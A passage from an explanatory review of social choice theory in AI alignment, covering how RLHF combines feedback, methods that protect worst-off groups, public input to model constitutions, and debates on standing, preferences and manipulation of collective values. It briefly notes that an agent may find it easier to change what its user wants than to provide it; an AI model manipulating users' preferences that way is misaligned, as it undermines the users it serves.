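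*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. With two comparisons per person and enough people, developers can work out how preferences are distributed across the population, then apply any rule of justice to that distribution. The proof assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features, that developers can ask about any combination of features, and that everyone's weights have the same overall size. A single comparison is enough if people answer only when their preference is strong.

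Under the same conditions, one ordinary comparison per person is enough to maximize total benefit. This doesn't contradict the result on distortion, because giving everyone's weights the same size rules out a minority that cares more than everyone else.

The practical obstacle is that developers must know which answers came from the same person, and Ge and colleagues note that datasets of comparisons typically don't keep this information. Keeping it would take little effort compared with collecting the comparisons, so there is a good case for doing so even if the conditions hold only roughly.

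### Protecting groups

Some methods replace the single reward model with several. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) divides people into groups with similar preferences and trains a reward model for each, alternating between estimating who belongs to which group and refitting the groups' models. It then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is doing worst. *MPO* (2025) lists practical drawbacks of this approach, including unstable training and the computation needed for several reward models.

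Comparisons can't show which group is worst off, because they don't fix the zero point of a group's scale, just as they don't fix a person's. The designer has to set the zero points another way, such as by measuring each group's gain over the original model.

Halpern and colleagues describe another approach, which several of them helped develop. It needs no groups and instead fits a small set of weighted reward models to match how the population's preferences are split. If 60% of people prefer A to B, models with about 60% of the weight should score A higher. The chatbot can then show users several answers, use the reward model that best matches a user's stated preferences, or pick a reward model at random each time. Matching the model to the user seems most attractive, but it could narrow the range of views people see.

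Another option is to choose among answers by lottery, as Nash learning does when majorities form a cycle. With the cycle among Ann, Ben and Cleo, it would choose each option a third of the time. But with the five voters it always chooses A, because a majority prefers A to each alternative, so the two people who rank A last always get their last choice.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that overlap, such as women and people over 60. The method keeps a separate lottery for each group. A user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted mixture of their lotteries, and each comparison the user makes updates all of them. This is meant to ensure that no single lottery would beat the method, on average, among the members of any group. The method's distortion within every group then has the same upper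 limit as Nash learning has for the whole population.

They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and on ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the second set of ratings while playing 16 personas. The program turned the ratings into one comparison per person. The table shows the average distortion for the group that did worst. A figure of 1.08 means the best single lottery for that group would have given it 8% more benefit.

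| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries for overlapping groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone together | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Picking at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, Nash learning left its worst-off group further behind than random picking did. It raised the population's average but made several groups worse off. In the other test, random picking did badly partly because two of the six answers were false.

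The tests probably make the new method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers deliberately included groups whose tastes differed from the average. The method also works only if the chatbot has data on which groups a user belongs to and can give different users different answers. Different answers are fine for coffee, but a kidney program must choose one patient for each kidney, even when groups of voters disagree.

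### Measuring the effect on each person

When one decision affects everybody, a designer needs to know who gains and who loses from it. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, developed a way to calculate this for choices between two options:

impact = average of [(features of option 1 − features of option 2) × (probability of choosing option 1 − ½)]

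The average covers all the questions the model will face. The impact is a list of numbers, one per feature, that measure how far the model's choices favour each feature. To get a person's benefit, the designer multiplies each number by the weight the person gives that feature and adds up the results. A benefit of zero means the person does no better or worse than if the model chose at random.

The paper proves that standard training has the same effect as picking a random labeller for each question and making the choice that person would make. This differs from the Borda result because the model here chooses each option with the probability that the reward model predicts, whereas a strongly optimized chatbot nearly always gives the answer with the highest reward. The proof also assumes that the training questions resemble the ones the model will face later.

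If labellers always choose the option they value more, and all of them are equally likely to judge each question, the procedure becomes a random dictatorship, so nobody can gain by answering falsely. But giving weak preferences as much weight as strong ones reduces total benefit, and in the worst case this loss has no upper limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the loss relative to the highest possible total on four sets of real choices. The table shows their results and how well their models predicted choices they had not been trained on.

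| Choices about | Benefit lost by random dictatorship | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine dilemmas | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The loss was larger where majorities were narrower. The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable, because a model that predicts only 60% of a person's choices is a poor guide to what benefits that person. All the figures also use the fitted weights without adjustment, so people who choose consistently count as caring more.

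The same framework lets a designer guarantee everyone a minimum benefit and then maximize the total. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Setting the minimum at the highest level everyone can reach gives the maximin solution. A lower minimum still protects people without giving the worst-off absolute priority.

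In data on chatbot answers from 2,387 people, standard training, random dictatorship and maximizing total benefit each left some people worse off than random choice would have. Adding a floor, which limits how much worse off anyone can be, prevented losses beyond the chosen limit, but the average benefit fell as the floor rose. Most of this drop came from protecting a small number of people. Whether protecting them is worth it depends on what they would otherwise lose. A floor is easier to defend when they would lose medical care than when they would get answers in a style they dislike.

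### Public input to a model's written rules

Developers also train models on written rules. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model uses a list of principles to compare answers, and its judgements replace some of the human comparisons. Halpern and colleagues point out that people's preferences about the principles must then be combined. Someone must decide which principles belong on the list and what to do when they conflict.

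Two laboratories have reported asking the public how AI models should behave. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose principles and vote on them. The team trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. Their views largely agreed with its Model Spec, the public description of the behavior it wants, and OpenAI changed some of the rules where they differed.

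In both projects, the company decided whom to ask and what to do with the answers. This is closer to what Lee and colleagues call indirect participation than to their food-rescue vote.

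## Can combining preferences replace moral argument?

Before asking the public anything, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI has to make some choices of its own. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone who builds an agent from people's views must first settle three matters:

- **Standing:** whose views count.
- **Measurement:** how the agent finds out what those views are.
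- **Aggregation:** how it combines them.

The agent can't settle these matters by asking society, because society's answer depends on how the agent settles them. Women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. An agent that tried to find out who should have a say would likewise need an initial list of people to ask.

Baum shows that these seemingly technical decisions are ethical, using the example of a self-driving car that must choose between speed and saving energy. If the car learns only from its passengers, it gives standing to the people who gain from speed but not to the other people who breathe the exhaust. Measuring preferences is just as difficult, because a passenger may drive fast herself but say that people should drive economically. The car could copy her driving or follow her advice, and either could seem to reflect her true view.

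Research on patience shows how much the measurement method can matter. Economists describe patience with a discount rate, the percentage by which people mark down gains and losses for each year they have to wait. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that found rates from −6% to infinity. Much of that variation apparently came from how researchers measured the rates. At 6%, a harm 50 years away counts about a twentieth as much as the same harm today. At −6% it counts 22 times as much, and at an infinite rate it doesn't count at all.

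A designer could try to avoid such inconsistencies by asking what people would want after long reflection. Baum argues that reflection doesn't always improve people's views. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned carefully to the conclusion that it is wrong to have children, which would end humanity if everyone acted on it. Someone still has to judge whether a conclusion like that is right.

These points defeat one reason for combining preferences, that it lets designers leave ethics to others. They also weaken the argument that crowds are wise, since calling the crowd's answer "better" requires a standard that doesn't come from the crowd. Baum accepts that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, but thinks this gives designers little guidance because it only reduces how much they impose their own views. That reduction may be worth more than Baum allows, at least when the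 alternative is a theory that one designer picks alone. Baum also points out that choosing a theory doesn't avoid the problem of standing, because a utilitarian must still decide whether future people's welfare counts.

### Children, future people and animals

About a quarter of humanity is under 15. Baum suggests that leaving children out may not matter much if their parents have a say, since parents care about their children's success. But parents are better at protecting their children's interests than at representing their children's opinions. Suppose 48% of adults and 60% of children favour a policy. It would fail if only adults voted, but pass with 51% if children made up a quarter of the voters.

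Future people are at greater risk, because people generally care less about the future than about the present. They also can't answer questions, so a living proxy would have to speak for them. The designer would choose the proxy and decide how many votes the proxy gets. If the votes matched the number of people who may ever live, the proxy would outvote everyone alive. A fixed share, such as 10%, would avoid this, but no vote could show that 10% is the right share.

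Animals raise the same difficulties more immediately, since robots already manage livestock on some farms. A robot that learns its values from farm managers might treat cows worse than a farmhand who feels sorry for them. If cows had standing, the robot could study their behaviour or scan their brains, but its designers would have to guess what the results mean and decide how much a cow's interests count. Baum considers giving less weight to less sophisticated minds, but notes that by the same reasoning humans should count for less than a cleverer machine.

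In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest that dedicated representatives might speak for small children and animals. This is sensible, but a cow can't instruct its representative. The representative needs a view of what is good for cows and how much it matters, which people can reach only by moral argument.

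### Does social choice theory hide moral questions or expose them?

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik go further, arguing that combining people's views moves moral questions rather than answering them, often hiding them inside a trained model or a vague procedure. The reward models behind chatbots are a good example. They resemble a Borda count, but their developers may never have discussed whether that rule is fair.

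Baum and Slavkovik present this as a disagreement with Conitzer and colleagues, who want social choice theory to guide how developers use human feedback. Conitzer and colleagues expect this to make AI systems fairer, to catch mistakes that a narrow group would miss and to win wider acceptance. One of their examples has 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
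|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three respectable rules give three different winners:

- The Borda count elects C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C. A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
- Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), which is a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest majority, A over B, and B wins.

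The example supports both sides. The designer's choice of rule decides the winner, as Baum and Slavkovik would expect. But social choice theory also lets a designer see this and compare the rules by their properties. Halpern and colleagues likewise argue that it helps developers find failures and handle disagreement explicitly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a "hidden ballot in the loss function", the formula that a language model's training minimizes. The complaint about hidden moral choices is much stronger against developers who never examine that ballot than against Conitzer and colleagues, who want to make it explicit.

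The two positions are more similar than they seem. Conitzer and colleagues never call aggregation neutral, and they say that deciding who the stakeholders are and how to weigh their input needs careful thought. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject voting, but they want its assumptions to be explicit and open to challenge and revision.

Baum and Slavkovik disagree with Conitzer and colleagues about how far the theory can settle moral questions. But both question anonymity, the requirement that it should make no difference who cast which ballot. Baum and Slavkovik object that identity sometimes matters morally. For example, people may let someone choose lunch on their birthday, and a person's experience may give their view special weight. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that anonymity always suits AI, since some people who judge a model's answers are more experienced than others.

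A more serious difficulty is that some decisions shouldn't be put to a vote. Baum and Slavkovik give the example of a user who considers nudity wrong and wants a phone that blocks it. What most other users find acceptable seems irrelevant to that choice. Amartya Sen turned this idea into a condition called liberalism, which lets each person decide some private matters. In 1970 he proved that it can conflict with unanimity.

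Sen's example was about a book, but a picture works as well. Ann disapproves of a nude picture that Ben would enjoy. She would most like nobody to see it, but would rather see it herself than let Ben enjoy it. Ben would most like Ann to see it, to broaden her mind, and would least like nobody to see it. If each of them decides what they see themselves, nobody seeing it ranks above Ann seeing it, and Ben seeing it ranks above nobody seeing it. But both prefer Ann seeing it to Ben seeing it, so the three judgements form a cycle.

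Social choice theory proves that a designer can't always respect both private choice and unanimous preference. It can make a moral argument more precise by showing what would be lost by giving up either principle, but the designer still needs that argument to decide between them.

### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

Even a perfect voting rule can combine the wrong information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things people call preferences. Elicited preferences are whatever researchers obtain by asking or observing people. Welfare preferences concern what is good for the person who holds them. All-things-considered preferences also take account of morality, law and other people.

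Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The answers are a fair guide to the users' immediate welfare, but not to whether the chatbot should generate the stories, because the developers didn't ask about that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto, even if most users would enjoy the chatbot.

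Chatbot companies often ask the people who compare answers which one is more helpful or less harmful, so these people are judging how well each answer meets a standard, not reporting what they would like for themselves. If most of them don't recognize an antisemitic trope, the majority will let it through. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people whom such content harms most, partly because they tend to know more about its effects.

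Preferences also change, sometimes for bad reasons. People may adapt to poverty or oppression by wanting less, and an agent that serves their present wishes would help keep them poor or oppressed. An agent may also find it easier to change what its user wants than to provide it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly concludes that preferences are evidence about how an AI system should behave but not the final standard, because they can be prejudiced, uninformed or self-defeating.

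A supporter of voting can accept part of this criticism and ask people for their all-things-considered judgements, much as the food-rescue project did. The copyright example is therefore a stronger objection to careless questions than to combining the answers. Preferences formed under pressure are a harder problem, because people may give the same answer even to a better question.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an agent should meet standards that suit its role and that stakeholders have negotiated. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should admit that it is unsure what its user wants, leave hard personal choices to the user, put the user's deeper values above a passing request and refuse to harm others. The assistant would still learn its user's preferences, but the standards would govern how it used them.

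One advantage is that people can agree on standards without agreeing on what matters most in life. Two drivers with opposite politics can both accept that cars stop at red lights. An agent also has less to learn if it needs to know only a limited set of norms rather than how everyone would rank every outcome.

### Modelling the reasons behind preferences

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents represent why people prefer what they do. Preference data may not distinguish someone who puts work before family out of ambition from someone who does so under social pressure. Written principles only partly avoid this problem, because an agent told to be helpful must still guess whether helping a student with a take-home exam means supplying the answers.

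Edelman and colleagues call their alternative "thick models of value". Such a model sets rules for what can count as a value and how values relate to one another, but leaves people to decide which values to hold. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which determines how to form a sentence but not what to say.

Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer looks for what people would pay attention to when deciding how to respond, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. It keeps considerations that matter for their own sake and leaves out those that are only a means to something else. A pairwise comparison would instead record which advice people prefer, and an open question might produce slogans such as "pro-life"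 or "pro-choice".

Models of this kind can also record that one value improves on others. For instance, honesty and tact may conflict, but respect for the listener can explain when each should come first. A ranking can't record that explanation. According to Edelman and colleagues, this is why preference models can't distinguish moral progress, such as the rejection of slavery, from an arbitrary change of taste.

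The method may find agreement partly because it filters out disagreement. A person who says "pro-life" may be repeating a slogan, or may have concluded after much thought that abortion is wrong. Translating that conclusion into compassion would lose the claim that abortion is wrong. Whoever decides what counts as a value therefore makes one of the measurement choices that Seth Baum described. Letting people correct the translation, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did with statements about preferences, would reduce the risk of mistranslation. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working systems.

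### Agreement needs a procedure too

Setting standards still requires a way to combine views, as Conitzer and colleagues point out about the written principles in constitutional AI. Suppose patients, doctors and hospital managers negotiate how a medical agent should respond when a patient refuses treatment. If they can't agree, they need a rule for combining their views, such as a vote, a veto or a chair who makes the final decision.

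Zhi-Xuan and colleagues anticipate the problem and offer several answers. An agent could follow standards that people would accept if they negotiated. Groups that disagree could use separate agents when the effects on outsiders are small. Where an agent could seriously harm others, the researchers hope people will still agree on minimum safety standards.

Separate agents work well for many everyday uses, but a hypothetical agreement raises the question of standing again, because somebody has to decide who takes part in the imagined negotiation. Somebody also has to predict what the participants would accept. Cows and future people can't bargain, so they need proxies here too.

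Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss two accounts of what makes an agreement fair. The first requires that everyone gain compared with a fair starting point, but leaves open what a fair starting point is. The second, which they find more promising, requires that the standards rest on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. Applying this test means judging whether an objection is good, rather than counting how many people share it, as in a vote. On this account, the proposal makes moral argument part of the design instead of replacing it.

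Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, worry that negotiators with bad values will approve those values. Where bribery is normal, for example, people might agree that an assistant should help arrange bribes. Kazeev and Phan would instead set minimum standards that no group can vote away. An agent should be competent, but only within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and the law. Beyond those standards, it could adapt to people's different values.

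A floor protects people who would lose a negotiation, but someone has to choose it. The law is an uncertain part of the floor because governments can pass unjust laws. Kazeev and Phan recognize that some governments require models to endorse particular claims, and that these requirements can conflict with accuracy and honesty. Developers would then have to obey or leave the market. Any floor therefore has to be justified by the reasons for what it contains.

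### Changing who is counted and what they want

A group that dislikes the result of a vote can try to change who votes or how they vote. Suppose 60 people favour one policy and 40 favour another. Removing 21 of the 60 reverses the majority, and so does adding 21 fake accounts on the other side. Persuasion requires only 11 people to switch, because each one takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other.

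Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, sorts such moves by target and by whether they change the system's design or come after it is fixed. The table gives examples.

| Target | Changing the design | After the design is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Give standing only to allies | Kill opponents or frighten them away |
| What people value | Ask loaded questions | Spread disinformation or force people to assimilate |
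| How views combine | Draw voting districts that favour one side | No separate category |

If an agent follows the combined values of everyone alive, a group can change what the agent counts as right by killing its opponents. Baum argues that past violence has already had this effect, because Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nature and future generations, and genocide left far fewer of them to ask. If AI systems' values were ever counted too, their owners could change the result without violence by copying the systems.

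Designers can't forbid every attempt to influence the outcome, because that would rule out good influences such as teaching ethics, which changes what people value, and the campaign for women's suffrage, which changed who counted. Baum therefore suggests judging an influence by three tests: whether an existing collective decision, such as a democratic law, supports it; whether it improves how the system counts people, measures their views or combines them; and whether it is good according to an independent moral theory.

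The killing of opponents shows why the last test matters. If only living adults have standing, the system's rules may still work as intended after the killing. In a dictatorship, there may also be no democratic law against it. Only an independent moral judgement would then condemn it.

Conitzer and colleagues discuss practical safeguards, including voting rules under which nobody gains by using several accounts, and methods from citizens' assemblies for choosing a representative group. Baum adds law enforcement, public debate and security against hacking. A designer could also record everyone's views before a decision and keep counting the views of people who die, so that nobody would gain by killing them. But this would make it harder for survivors to change their recorded views and for children to be included later.

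Protecting what people want is harder, because persuasion and manipulation can look alike in the data. Edelman and colleagues suggest asking whether a person would endorse a change in their preferences on reflection, for example because it corrected an oversight. This test distinguishes changes caused by a new argument from those caused by an addictive app better than a record of choices does, though skilled manipulation may leave people sincerely grateful for it.

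Baum also considers limiting what the vote can decide. An agent might mainly maximize everyone's experienced well-being and follow people's combined values only where doing so reduces well-being only slightly. Manipulating the vote would then achieve less, but everyone would have to live under a theory that many reject. The hard constraints that Greene and colleagues proposed in 2016 would be less demanding. For instance, an agent could refuse to count any result that somebody obtained by violence and leave the rest to the voters.
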